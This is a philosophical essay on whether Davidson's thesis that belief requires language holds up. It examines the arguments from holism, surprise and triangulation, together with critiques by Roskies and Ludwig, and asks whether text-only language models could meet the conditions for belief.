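# Does belief require language, and do text-only language models meet the requirement?

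## What does it mean to say that belief requires language?

The philosopher Donald Davidson held that only a creature with a language can have beliefs. He argued for this in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and again in *Rational Animals* (1982). In *Rational Animals*, he conceded that "Why animals can't think", the title of his earlier talks on the subject, was tendentious, because he had argued only that thinking requires language. He did, however, also believe that only humans have language.

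Language models are a test case that Davidson did not live to see. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text, and current ones answer questions on almost any subject in fluent English. Unlike a dog, which has senses and appetites but no language, some of these models have only sentences. Whether Davidson's argument shows anything about them depends on what he meant by "belief" and "language", and he used "language" in a demanding sense.

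A belief can be as ordinary as the belief that there is eggplant for dinner. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, which gives this example, believing that there is eggplant for dinner means holding it true, and desiring it means wanting it to be true. Someone could also fear that there is eggplant for dinner, or wonder whether there is. Philosophers call all of these states propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition, something that can be true or false. Murphy explains in the course notes *Donald Davidson* that once something can be true, one can hope that it is, fear that it is, or intend to make it so. An itch is a mental state but not a propositional attitude, because it isn't directed at anything that can be true or false.

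Propositional attitudes also depend on how their objects are described. A man may intend to bite the apple in his hand without intending to bite the only apple with a worm in it, even though they are the same apple. But if he bites the apple in his hand, he bites the one with the worm, whatever he intended. Davidson thinks that language lets us draw such distinctions and that they are hard to make sense of without speech. He later developed this difficulty using the example of a dog barking up the wrong tree.

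Davidson says that neither thought nor language can be fully explained in terms of the other, and that neither has priority. Philosophers who connect the two usually do explain one in terms of the other, either by treating language as a device for passing on thoughts or by treating thinking as silent talk or a readiness to talk. The controversial half of Davidson's interdependence thesis is that a creature cannot have thoughts (his term for all the propositional attitudes) unless it interprets the speech of another.

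For Davidson, an interpreter is someone who works out what another speaker means and believes. Having a language is therefore primarily a matter of understanding, and speaking plays only an indirect role in his argument. He thinks a speaker must also be an interpreter, but he leaves open whether an interpreter must be a speaker. The interpreter and the speaker need not share a language, as long as each can work out what the other means.

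The thesis is weaker in some respects than it sounds. Davidson does not reduce thinking to talking, and he allows that people have thoughts they cannot find words for, or for which no words exist. But in *Rational Animals* he denies that a creature with no language at all could have any thoughts. So a person lost for words is not a counterexample to the thesis, though a thinker who had never understood anybody would be one.

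### The argument in outline

Davidson speaks of two steps, but they rest on a point he thinks he has already shown, so it is easier to count three steps.

Davidson's first step is to claim that every propositional attitude needs a background of beliefs. A woman who wonders whether a gun is loaded has no belief about whether it is. But she must believe that a gun is a weapon, that it is a more or less lasting physical object, and much else, or her question would not be about a gun. Davidson doesn't require any particular list of beliefs, but he holds that a thought's identity depends on its relations to other thoughts, including those it follows from and those that follow from it. A belief with different relations would therefore be a different belief. It also follows that a believer's beliefs must largely cohere. People do hold irrational beliefs, on this view, but only against a background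 of coherent ones.

This view is called holism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by the British philosopher Michael Dummett to the parallel claim about meaning. If that claim were true, a learner would seemingly have to grasp a whole language all at once, but people learn languages piece by piece. Davidson grants that there are borderline cases, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Holism also leaves open that a creature could have many interconnected beliefs without having a language. Davidson admits that holism alone does not establish his conclusion, and writes that it suggests only that "there probably can't be much thought without language".

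The second step is meant to close that gap. It holds that to have a belief, one must have the concept of belief, which is the understanding that someone can take things to be a certain way and be wrong. Murphy illustrates it with the hammer orchid, whose lip resembles a female wasp. Male wasps try to mate with it and spread its pollen. Murphy thinks the wasp has not made a mistake, because it has no belief that could be mistaken and simply does what it does, whereas a man in a comparable situation could have a false belief about what was in front of him. The example gives the step little support, since anyone inclined to credit the wasp with a false belief will go on doing so. Davidson's own support for the step comes from surprise, which is the recognition that something one believed was false.

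The third step is that the concept of belief requires language. Anyone who interprets a speaker must distinguish the sentences the speaker holds true from the sentences that are true. The two usually coincide, and when they don't, the interpreter has to count the difference as error. Davidson argues that we get the idea of belief only from this work of fitting what people take to be true to what is true. In 1982 he added an analogy, triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same object and to each other.

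If all three steps are true, a creature without language has no concept of belief, so it has no beliefs, and therefore no propositional attitudes of any kind. In *Rational Animals*, Davidson puts the word "argument" in quotation marks and warns that his reasoning can be challenged at several points. The second and third steps are the most open to challenge, because a philosopher can fully accept holism without accepting either of them.

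### How an interpreter finds beliefs

The third step relies on an account of how people understand one another. Davidson considers the hardest case, which he calls radical interpretation, where an interpreter must work out a speaker's meanings and beliefs from observed behaviour and circumstances alone. He adapted the idea from his teacher W. V. Quine, who had imagined a linguist translating a completely unknown language without a dictionary or a bilingual guide.

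Suppose an interpreter who knows no English hears Smith say "It is raining" while rain falls near him. She can often tell that Smith accepts the sentence as true before she has any idea what it means. Davidson calls this attitude "holding true." To recognize it, she needs to know something about what Smith wants and is doing, but she doesn't need a translation, so she can use it as a starting point for interpreting him.

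Knowing that Smith holds the sentence true does not by itself tell the interpreter what he believes or what the sentence means. He holds it true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes, and she observes only the combined effect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* quotes Davidson's phrase for this effect, a "vector of two forces". If the words mean that it is raining, Smith believes that it is raining. If they mean that the sun is shining, he believes that the sun is shining, even though he is standing in the rain. Either pairing fits the fact that he holds the sentence true. She could work out the meaning from the belief, or the belief from the meaning, but she starts with neither.

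Davidson had met the same problem in decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, where he did much of his early work. Someone who takes an apple and leaves a pear may prefer apples, red things, or whatever is on his left. His choice depends on both what he wants and what he believes about the options, and an observer can't tell the two apart by looking at a single choice. The philosopher Frank Ramsey showed that an observer can do so with a long series of choices, if they form a consistent pattern. Davidson wanted to separate meaning from belief in a similar way.

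So the interpreter holds one unknown still. She assumes that Smith is right about the weather he is standing in. This is an application of the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must find the speaker mostly right about the surroundings and mostly consistent. With the belief fixed, she can form a hypothesis about the meaning:

"It is raining" is true, when speaker x says it at time t, if and only if it is raining near x at t.

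Hearing Smith say "It is raining" on one wet morning gives the interpreter little evidence of what the sentence means. She has to test her hypothesis on other days, with other speakers, and on other sentences that contain some of the same words. As she does, she revises her guesses about meaning and belief in light of each other until neither needs much further change. After that she can conclude that Smith is sometimes wrong. Suppose he is at a window one dry afternoon and says "It is raining" while a neighbour's hose sprays the glass. The best account of everything he has said and done may be that his words mean what they always meant and that he is mistaken about the weather.

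The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the principle of charity into two assumptions: that the speaker reasons more or less logically (coherence), and that he believes roughly what the interpreter would believe in his place (correspondence). It treats coherence as a condition for there being anything to interpret. Davidson's argument against massive error rests on holism. We say that some of the ancients believed the earth was flat, but Davidson asks how clear it is that their belief was about the earth if they believed almost nothing that we believe about it. An interpreter can identify a few mistakes when most of the speaker's beliefs are true, but if there are too many, nobody can tell what the mistakes are about.

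The method can produce different theories of what Smith means and believes that fit all of Smith's behaviour equally well, and some philosophers have concluded that on Davidson's view there is no fact about what Smith believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson replies by comparing these theories to temperature scales. Fahrenheit and Celsius assign different numbers to the same bath, but the bath is just as warm on either scale, because both capture the same pattern. The comparison works only if the rival theories also capture the same pattern in the speaker's behaviour, and with an unfamiliar kind of speaker it is in doubt whether there is such a pattern.

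### What a text-only language model is

Smith's interpreter could match his sentence to the rain because she could see it and he could feel it. A text-only language model takes in only text, in training and in use, and produces only text, so its interpreter can't rely on a shared perception of the rain.

Engineers build one in two main stages. They first assemble a corpus, an enormous collection of web pages, books, articles and computer code, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, often billions, and its task is to predict each token from the tokens before it. Given "It has been raining all", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps a high one to "day" and a minute one to "spoon". The training procedure checks which token came next in the corpus and shifts the numbers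 slightly, so that the model would have given that token a higher probability. In symbols, for a text with tokens w₁ to wₙ, training pushes up the product

p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of a token given everything before it. To write, the finished model selects a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

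At the end of this stage the model continues documents, so it may follow a question with more questions, as in an exam paper, instead of answering it. In the second stage engineers therefore train it on example conversations and then on feedback. People, or other models standing in for them, compare several answers, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more probable. The preferences change the model's numbers, but they are never part of its input, which is still text.

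A text-only language model receives no light, sound or touch. When its training corpus includes someone's remark about the rain, it may also include another person's description of the same storm, but the model cannot observe the weather to check either account.

Most of the leading systems of 2026 also accept images or use tools such as search engines and programs that run code, so they are not text-only in this sense. The text-only case still tests Davidson's argument most sharply, because any beliefs such a model had could come only from what text can supply. If a system with a camera seemed to have beliefs, they might depend on the camera. And if a text-only model has no beliefs, then it lacks something that a practically unlimited supply of sentences did not provide, and Davidson's conditions should help identify what that is.

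### Why fluent sentences are not enough

There is a tempting short way with the question. Belief requires language, language models plainly have language, so language models have beliefs.

If belief requires language, then anything that has beliefs has a language. It doesn't follow that producing fluent sentences is sufficient for belief, just as fire requires oxygen but a room can contain oxygen without being on fire. The requirement does imply that a model with no language has no beliefs, but it doesn't settle whether a model that has language also has beliefs.

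The short way also shifts between two senses of "language", producing sentences and interpreting other speakers. A loudspeaker at a railway station produces faultless sentences about delayed trains, and nobody thinks it believes them. A language model does far more than play back recordings. It composes new sentences that fit the question, which is a reason to take the question of belief seriously. But composing apt sentences is still producing them, and Davidson's argument requires an interpreter, someone who understands others as holding things true and sometimes getting them wrong. No definition of "language" can settle whether producing apt sentences on this scale is good evidence of such understanding.

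Davidson considered the proposal that to have a thought is just to be disposed to utter certain sentences with the appropriate force in certain circumstances. This would have brought the two claims much closer together. Only a creature with a language could think, more or less by definition, and a machine with the right dispositions would have a strong claim to thoughts. He declined it, saying that it was a proposal and he was looking for an argument. To say that Jones believes that snow is white is to describe Jones's state of mind. A speaker of the language in that state could sincerely say "Snow is white", but the description doesn't rule out that a creature without language could be in the same state.

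Davidson also thought that speech requires belief. In *Rational Animals* he says that linguistic communication is enough to show a grasp of the difference between what someone believes and what is the case. *Thought and Talk* starts from the claim, which he regards as obvious, that speaking depends on thinking. Suppose that a woman says in English, "The candle is out". She must intend to produce words that are true if and only if a certain candle is out at that moment, and she must believe that the sounds she makes are such words. Fluent speakers rarely think about these intentions and beliefs, but without them she would not be speaking English, and without any thoughts of this kind she would not be speaking at all.

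So Davidson does accept that speaking is sufficient for belief, but he means speaking in the full sense, meaning something by one's words, and having beliefs is already part of that. A defender of machine belief who calls a model's sentences speech in this sense therefore assumes what is in dispute, as does a sceptic who dismisses them as mere text on the ground that nothing believes them. They disagree about whether language models speak in the full sense, and if the interdependence thesis is right, they cannot settle that before turning to belief. They would have to work out both from the same evidence, as the interpreter did with Smith.

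## Why should a believer need the concept of belief?

The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple instead, and the dog stands barking at the oak. Malcolm thought it right to say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. But he held that the dog, unlike a person, cannot have the thought that the cat went up the oak, because that would require awareness of its own awareness. He thought a creature needs language only to have such a thought.

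Davidson holds that anything that has a belief must also have the concept of belief, so if the concept requires language, belief does too. Without this premise, the rest of his argument would show only that creatures without language can't think about beliefs, which Malcolm already accepted.

### The coin in the pocket

Davidson supports the step with an example. He believes there is a coin in his pocket. He empties the pocket, finds no coin, and is surprised.

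A man used to believe there was a coin in his pocket, and now he doesn't. Davidson says that this change is not enough for surprise, since a person can lose a belief without noticing. To be surprised, the man must also be aware of a contrast between what he believed a moment ago and what he believes now. He comes to believe that his original belief was false. This new belief is about a belief, so he could not have it without the concept of belief. Being startled doesn't require a prior belief, since a slamming door can startle a creature that had no opinion about the door.

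The example also involves objective truth. His belief about the coin was false because the pocket was empty, whatever he thought. Someone who recognises this has the idea of a reality that does not depend on his beliefs.

So far, Davidson has argued that a surprised person has the concept of belief. He still has to show that every believer has it. Laid out in full, his reasoning is roughly this:

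1. To have any belief, a creature must have a large stock of beliefs.
2. A creature with such a stock is open to surprise about some of them.
3. To be surprised in this way is, among other things, to believe that an earlier belief was false.
4. To believe that a belief was false, a creature needs the concept of belief.
5. So a creature with any beliefs has the concept of belief.

He concludes that being open to surprise about some things is both necessary and sufficient for thought.

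Line 2 is the weak point, and Davidson says little to defend it. A believer must plausibly be able to change its mind, because a state that nothing could dislodge would hardly count as a belief. But he has just insisted that surprise takes more than a change of mind. If Malcolm's dog saw the cat in the maple and ran over to it, the dog would, on Malcolm's view, have changed its mind. Malcolm and Davidson disagree about whether, to have beliefs, the dog would also have to be able to realise that it had been wrong. The coin example doesn't settle this, because the believer in it is an adult philosopher who can obviously do both.

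Davidson discusses a believer without language, borrowed from the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur is a superdog from another planet who hatches alone on Earth and never meets another creature, while people watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of shiny metal and tries to hammer it out, but fails. He tries again more slowly, fails again, paces about, and then sits still for fifteen minutes. Suddenly he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, and succeeds. Weiss thinks the watchers now have strong evidence that Arthur has reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has reflective thoughts and therefore beliefs, but complains that Weiss describes Arthur's movements in words that beg the question. Davidson doesn't say what Arthur could do, short of talking, to justify the description.

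### Mistakes by the thinker's own lights

Davidson returned to the step in "The Problem of Objectivity", a 1994 lecture that opens the collection *Problems of Rationality* (2004). He still uses an example of surprise, in which a man believes there is a dragon in the closet, opens the door and finds none. But he now says that surprise can't explain how anyone comes to have the concept of objective truth, because nobody can be surprised without already having it. Couto (2022) thinks that Davidson replaced surprise with the concept of belief in his later papers, and that this protects him from objections to the earlier argument. It would be more accurate to say that he kept surprise as an illustration but stopped basing the argument on it.

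Davidson uses the idea of error to argue that a believer needs the concept of belief. Suppose engineers design a robot that can move about, sense its surroundings, find energy, defend itself and learn, so that it can survive in a hostile environment. It can also make mistakes, but Davidson says that these are mistakes only from the engineers' point of view, because the purpose it fails to serve is theirs. Nothing in the design gives the robot the idea of a mistake, so it has no idea of a difference between how things seem and how they are. Similarly, he says that an earthworm that eats poison has not mistaken it for food, because the poison simply triggered its eating. A creature could even construct a map of its surroundings without having any idea that it was a map, or that it might be wrong.

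These examples are persuasive about worms, but they don't explain why nothing could have a belief without the idea of error. Davidson has a more general argument for that. To believe or hope that there is a coin in one's pocket, or to wonder whether there is, one must understand the proposition that there is a coin there. Understanding that proposition means knowing what it would be for it to be true. This requires the concept of truth, which includes the understanding that a proposition can be true or false whatever anyone believes about it. So a believer knows that its beliefs may be wrong, though it need not be able to find out whether they are, or even care. Davidson, for example, understands what it would be for it to have rained in Perth on 1 May 1912, but has no interest in whether it did.

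The doubtful step is the one from knowing what it would be for a proposition to be true to having the concept of truth. Someone who knows what it would be for a coin to be in her pocket knows something about coins and pockets. She can look for the coin, and stop when she finds it or gives up, without any thought about truth. Davidson would answer that this is only an ability to sort things, like a hummingbird's ability to feed at red flowers, and that sorting things isn't enough for having concepts of them. But he also says that he reserves the word "concept" for cases where a creature can make a mistake from its own point of view, and that choice doesn't refute an opponent who uses the word more broadly. His reason for being strict is that if sorting were enough, earthworms would have the concepts of dry and moist, and sunflowers the concepts of day and night. That is a good reason for a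 stricter standard, but standards other than Davidson's would also exclude sunflowers.

### Three readings of "the concept of belief"

How much does a believer have to understand, then, to have the concept of belief? The philosopher Adina Roskies thinks that Davidson's argument seems convincing only because the answer shifts halfway through. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), reconstructs what she calls his Master Argument:

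- M1. A creature with propositional attitudes has beliefs.
- M2. A creature with beliefs has a concept of belief.
- M3. A creature with a concept of belief has language.
- MC. So a creature with propositional attitudes has language.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and Roskies accepts M1. M2 is the step that the coin is supposed to support. She also finds a version of the argument that uses objective truth:

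- O1. A creature with propositional attitudes has beliefs.
- O2. A creature with beliefs has a concept of objective truth.
- O3. A creature with a concept of objective truth has language.
- OC. So propositional attitudes require language.

The version from surprise needs an extra premise:

- S1. A creature with propositional attitudes has beliefs.
- S2. A creature with beliefs has a concept of belief.
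- S3. A creature has a concept of belief if and only if it is capable of surprise.
- S4. A creature capable of surprise has language.
- SC. So propositional attitudes require language.

Roskies distinguishes three readings of "concept of belief". On the robust reading, a creature with the concept can attribute a false picture of the world to others and recognises what circumstances would give someone one. On the weak reading, which she calls deflationary, the creature understands only that the world can differ from how it appears or from how one takes it to be. On the intermediate reading, the creature can attribute to itself and others mental states that represent the world, but it need not meet all the demands of the robust reading.

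Psychologists test for the robust concept with false-belief tasks. Typically, a child watches a character put a toy in a basket and leave the room. Someone then moves the toy to a box, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. According to Roskies, most developmental psychologists think children cannot pass until about age four. But two- and three-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. If they do, M2 is false on the robust reading. Some psychologists object that the classic tasks demand too much language or self-control, and that infants show an understanding of false belief in silent versions. If these psychologists are right, Roskies argues, M3 is false, because infants have the concept before they have language.

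The nonverbal result she relies on comes from Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon, who reported in 2005 that 15-month-olds looked longer when an adult's actions didn't fit the adult's false belief. Related findings have replicated badly. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, a team that included two of the original researchers tested whether 160 two-year-olds looked in advance to where someone was about to act. Even when the person's beliefs made no difference, only about half did, which casts doubt on the task as much as on the children. Kaltefleiter (2022) repeated another nonverbal task with the same 185 children at ages two, three and four, and could not reproduce the original result at any age. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), Schuwerk, Kampis and a large group of colleagues, including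 Baillargeon, tested the simpler ability to distinguish a person who knew something from a person who didn't. The anticipatory looks of 703 adults showed this distinction, but those of 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not. All three studies measured where children look beforehand, whereas Onishi and Baillargeon measured how long they look afterwards, so none directly tests the 2005 result. Still, Poulin-Dubois and Rakoczy (2018) argue that the original infant findings may be false positives, and that it remains open whether infants have a full understanding of other minds.

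These failures weaken Roskies's case against M3, but they don't save the robust reading, because the talking three-year-olds still count against M2. A defender of Davidson would have to say that those children do have the robust concept and fail the spoken test for some other reason. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) describe the possibility that answering an experimenter's direct question uses up most of a toddler's mental resources and leaves too little for thinking about false beliefs. This explanation, which Roskies overlooks, would save both premises, since toddlers who answer questions already have language. But if the question were the only obstacle, silent tests should reveal the concept in two-year-olds, and recent ones mostly haven't. Roskies grants that nothing in Davidson's writing commits him to the robust reading.

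Davidson's own words fit the weak reading better. In "The Problem of Objectivity" he requires only an awareness, "no matter how inarticulately held", that what one thinks may be true or false. Roskies considers whether he might mean something more technical by objective truth, such as a logician's definition, but O2 would then be false, because people who never study philosophy have beliefs. M2 looks much more plausible on the weak reading, so she attacks the argument's other claim, that this modest understanding requires language.

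Roskies's main evidence is a 1992 experiment by the psychologist Karen Wynn. Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, put it behind a screen, and then did the same with a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants saw either two toys or only one, and they looked longer at one. Roskies takes the longer look as a sign of surprise, more than a year before the infants could talk. She adds that monkeys respond in the same way to unexpected outcomes, so Davidson can't reply that infants are surprised only because they have an immature capacity for language. If she is right, S4 and O3 are both false. But she says in a footnote that the psychologist Susan Carey, in unpublished work, questions how to interpret some of the evidence for thought without language.

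The intermediate reading has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker requires a believer to attribute some mental states to others. Roskies thinks that animals meet this requirement, since low-ranking chimpanzees approach food only when a dominant male can't see it. (She calls them rhesus monkeys, but the study she cites is about chimpanzees.) The stronger requires a believer to attribute beliefs as such. Roskies finds no compelling evidence that animals do this, so she relies on the 15-month-olds, though she concedes that the evidence here is the least secure. The failed replications weaken her argument most on this version. But she also asks why a believer should need to attribute beliefs to anyone, and says that Davidson gives no positive argument for this requirement.

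Butterfill (2001), in *Awareness of Belief*, distinguishes mindreading from interpretation in a way that makes the chimpanzees less of a problem for Davidson. Suppose that Molly thinks it is raining and Tom thinks it isn't. Tom might keep track of how Molly's belief differs from his, and predict that she will take an umbrella, without understanding that one of them must be wrong. Butterfill calls this mindreading. An interpreter understands why Molly's belief gives her a reason to take the umbrella, and Butterfill argues that this involves understanding that beliefs can be false. Davidson's believers have to be interpreters in this sense, whereas chimpanzees that avoid a rival's gaze may be at most mindreaders.

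Roskies argues that M2 is plausible when "concept of belief" means something weak, and M3 when it means something robust, so Davidson can't combine the two. For example, suppose every believer can tell appearance from reality, and everyone who passes false-belief tests has language. It doesn't follow that every believer has language, because some believers may be able to tell appearance from reality but fail the tests.

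### What a long look shows

Davidson's best reply is that having an expectation fail, as Wynn's infants did, is not the same as recognising an error. Roskies describes the infant as comparing what it expected with what it sees, and giving priority to what it sees. She thinks this is essentially what it means to recognise that beliefs can fail to match the world. But a supermarket self-checkout does something similar. It stores a weight for each item, and when a customer puts something lighter in the bag, it compares the two weights, relies on the measured one, and stops. Nobody thinks the checkout has realised it was wrong. An infant is capable of far more than a checkout, but a longer look does not by itself show that the infant has the idea of having been wrong.

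Couto defends Davidson along these lines with the example of young vervet monkeys, whose elders seem to correct their mistaken alarm calls. The young monkeys' calls improve, but this doesn't show whether the monkeys recognise that they were wrong. Couto quotes Davidson's remark that toilet training a child or a dog is like fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow. In both cases the behaviour improves without anything mastering a concept.

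The reply blocks the inference from looking times, but it makes Davidson's requirement harder to justify. If comparing and correcting are not enough, a believer must also pick out its own earlier state as a belief and judge that belief false. This takes a richer understanding than the weak reading seemed to require. The more of it Davidson demands in order to exclude infants, the less obvious it is that an infant would need it to believe that there are two toys behind a screen.

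It also becomes hard to say how any speechless creature could show that it recognises an error. Couto accepts this and concludes that Davidson's arguments support scepticism about whether speechless creatures think, but don't show that they don't. Davidson claims more than this, but it may be the most his arguments can establish.

### Does believing have to come first?

Roskies has another objection, which doesn't depend on experiments. A creature must be able to believe things before it can have beliefs about its beliefs. So belief seems to come before the concept of belief, and a creature might have beliefs without ever acquiring the concept.

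Davidson can answer that neither belief nor the concept of belief comes first. The two might arrive together, just as neither twin becomes a twin before the other. In "The Problem of Objectivity" he allows that there is a continuum of cases and little point in deciding exactly where thought begins. His requirement also doesn't lead to an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. He says he is not claiming that all thinking is self-conscious, or that whoever believes something must also believe that she believes it. When he does come to believe that his belief about the coin was false, he forms a further belief without needing a new concept.

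This shows that the requirement is coherent, but it gives us no reason to accept it. Many philosophers think the requirement is too intellectually demanding. People hold most of their beliefs without ever thinking of them as beliefs. They could if asked, but it is unclear why that ability should be part of what makes them believers. Roskies accepts that a creature might need the concept of belief for a richer kind of rationality, in which it examines its own reasons, but she sees no clear argument that it needs the concept to have beliefs.

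Davidson's requirement would solve a real problem. Anyone who credits speechless creatures with beliefs has to say how a belief differs from a state that merely steers behaviour in a useful way. For example, an observer who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain one by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane and believed it could do so by turning left. Davidson says this explanation would be useful but wrong. But someone could distinguish beliefs from such states without requiring that a believer have the concept of belief. They could require instead that a belief combine with many other states to produce a wide range of actions, and that it change in response to evidence. A dog might pass this test, though a missile would fail it. Davidson's arguments don't rule out an account of this kind, so the second step is a serious proposal that he hasn't shown to be true.

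### What a language model would need

On the weak reading, a language model would have to grasp that things may not be as it takes them to be. An infant can see what is behind the screen when it drops, but a text-only model receives only text, so it would have to treat some of that text as showing that it had been wrong. High surprisal, meaning that the model assigned a piece of text a low probability, would not be enough if the reply about looking times is sound.

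On the intermediate reading, the model would have to attribute mental states to others, for instance by inferring from a conversation that Molly thinks it is raining and Tom doesn't. To count as an interpreter in Butterfill's sense, it would also have to understand why Molly's belief gives her a reason to take an umbrella, and that either she or Tom is mistaken. On the robust reading, it would have to follow who saw what, work out which false belief someone had formed as a result, and expect that person to act on it. Experimenters can give a model such tests in writing. If Roskies is right about Wynn's infants, children meet the weak requirement years before the robust one. A model need not meet them in the same order, since it learns from many stories about mistaken people and never watches scenes like the ones Wynn showed infants.

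If the second step is false, a model could lack the concept of belief on all three readings and still have beliefs. Like the dog in Malcolm's example, it would believe things without being able to think about its beliefs. It would still have to meet the other conditions for belief, including having the background of connected beliefs that Davidson's holism requires.

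## Why should the concept of belief need communication?

Even if Davidson is right that every believer has the concept of belief, a castaway who had lived alone since birth might have worked out the concept by noticing her own mistakes. She would then have beliefs but no language, and Davidson's conclusion would be false. The third step of his argument therefore has to rule out this possibility.

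Davidson can show fairly easily that anyone who communicates has the concept of objective truth, because people who understand each other must each have the idea of a world they share. To rule out the castaway, he must also show that nobody could have the concept without communication.

### The observer bolted to the earth

At this point *Rational Animals* offers a comparison with measuring distance. Davidson imagines that he is bolted to the earth. He can see a tree and knows that it lies somewhere along a line running out from him, but he can't tell how far along. If he could move about, he could triangulate, as surveyors do. He would mark off a baseline of known length b and measure, at each end, the angle between the baseline and the line to the tree. If the angles are α and β, the tree's distance from the baseline is

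b ÷ (cot α + cot β).

With a baseline of 100 metres and an angle of 45 degrees at each end, the tree is 50 metres away.

Davidson thinks our sense of objectivity comes from another sort of triangulation, which requires two creatures interacting with the same object. The second creature provides a second viewpoint, and language connects it to the first. Davidson calls this connection "the base line formed between the creatures by language" and thinks it gives each creature the idea of how things objectively are.

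The philosopher Kirk Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, points out that Davidson thinks the bolted observer couldn't give any content to the question of where the tree is, which is a stronger claim than that the observer couldn't find out. Similarly, without a second point of view, the castaway can't even think that she has made a mistake, so her trouble isn't that she is bad at detecting her mistakes.

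Davidson admits in *Rational Animals* that he has no proof that the concept of belief needs communication, and he offers an analogy that might persuade instead. He is less cautious in the later *Indeterminism and Antirealism*, where he says that without communication we would have nothing on which to base the idea of being wrong.

The analogy also counts against his argument. An observer who is free to move can get a second viewpoint alone, by standing somewhere else. Even the bolted observer has two eyes a few centimetres apart, which provide a short baseline. If one observer can measure distances alone, the analogy gives no reason why one thinker couldn't get the idea of error alone, by looking at something twice.

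### The dog, the light and the retina

In the 1990s Davidson used triangulation to address a second problem. When a woman sees a dog and thinks that there is a dog, the dog is a cause of her thought. So are the light that travels from the dog to her eye, the image on her retina, and the dog's parents. Davidson holds that the content of our simplest thoughts depends on what typically causes them, so he has to explain why the dog, rather than one of the other causes, determines what her thought is about.

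He answers by adding a second observer. Both observers see the dog, though different light enters their eyes and forms different retinal images. The common cause of their responses lies where their lines of sight cross.

In *Externalisms*, a 1996 symposium paper, Davidson explains this with lions. An observer who watches a lioness stalk a gazelle says that she is attending to the gazelle, but he picks out the gazelle partly because it has caught his own attention. When a second lioness joins the hunt, he can compare the two animals' responses and look for what prompts both, so identifying the object depends less on him. If the lionesses cooperate, each watches the other as well as the gazelle, which completes the triangle between the two animals and their prey.

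This job requires other creatures but not language, since the lionesses have none. So Davidson says that the triangle is necessary for thought but not sufficient. His example is an African bird that leads people to beehives, corrects their course when they stray, and shares the honey once they break in. He sees no reason to credit the bird with beliefs or intentions, because nothing suggests that it has the idea of a false belief or a failed intention.

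Davidson illustrates what is missing with another example. A crowd mutters "Cow" whenever a cow appears. Someone brings in a fake cow, and everyone falls silent except one man, who says "Cow" as usual. The man may simply have a different habit from the others, rather than be making a mistake. Davidson says their disagreement makes the idea of error possible but isn't enough to give them that idea. For that, they must also be able to notice each other's reactions and communicate in language. He calls the appeal to language unhelpful because anyone who has language already has thought, which is what he set out to explain. He says we probably can't tell how a learner comes to have the idea of error.

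Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, doubts that adding a second observer picks out the right cause. Suppose two people watching the news on television cry out at the same moment. Their retinal images are private, but they share the screen, the signal in the cable, the studio, and the distant event in the report, all of which caused both cries. Davidson had suggested choosing the nearest shared cause. Ludwig replies that the nearest shared cause here would be the light in front of the screen, which is not what the viewers are crying out about.

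Causes also have to be sorted into kinds, and any two occasions are alike in endless ways, as are any two responses. In practice people rely on what strikes them as similar. Ludwig argues that Davidson can't appeal to this, because Davidson wants to show how facts about thought rest on public facts that don't already mention anyone's mind. Davidson holds that the similarities that matter in a triangle are the ones the creatures find in each other's behaviour, not the ones a spectator reads into it. But if one creature's sense of similarity can't settle what it is responding to, it is not obvious why adding a second creature's would.

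### Ludwig's reconstruction

The second job would show at most that a thinker needs company. To show that a thinker needs language, Davidson has to rely on the first. Ludwig sets out the argument for it like this:

1. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have the concept of error, or of objective truth.
2. A creature has the concept of error only if its experience and behaviour give scope for applying the concept correctly.
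3. They give such scope if, and only if, the creature shares a language with another creature with which it is, or has been, in communication.
4. So, from 2 and 3, a creature has the concept of error only if it shares a language with another creature with which it is, or has been, in communication.
5. So, from 1 and 4, the same is true of the concept of belief.

Together with the claim that every believer has the concept of belief, this implies that every believer has a language.

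Davidson never states the second premise, but Ludwig supplies it because the argument depends on it. The thought behind it, which Ludwig traces to Kant, is that it makes sense to credit a creature with a concept only if the creature has some use for that concept. If nothing that happened to a creature could ever look to it like a mistake, it would have no use for the concept of a mistake.

The third premise contains two claims, and Ludwig accepts the first, that communication gives the concept of error a use. Suppose a speaker sees a hedgehog and says, "Lo, a rabbit". Her listener has always taken her word "rabbit" to mean rabbit, and this has worked well. He could now decide that the word covers hedgehogs too. But if she can't see the animal's head from where she is standing, he makes better sense of her by supposing that she is wrong, which requires the concept of error.

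Ludwig rejects the second claim, that only communication gives the concept a use, and offers two counterexamples. In the first, someone sees what she takes to be a man standing on a hillside. She walks towards him, and two minutes later she sees only a small withered tree where she thought the man was. Her two beliefs don't contradict each other, since there could have been a man there earlier and a tree there now. But she also believes that two things can't be in the same place at once, that withered trees don't take root within minutes, and that men don't turn into trees. She can't consistently keep all of these beliefs, and the most sensible one to give up is that she saw a man. To make sense of what happened, she can say that she was wrong, just as the listener said that the speaker was wrong about the hedgehog, but without a second person being involved.

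Ludwig grants that the walker could drop the old belief without thinking of it as a belief at all. This concession is not fatal, even though Davidson insists that changing one's mind is not the same as recognising an error. The second premise concerns only whether the walker's experience would give her a use for the concept of error, and if she has the concept, it plainly would.

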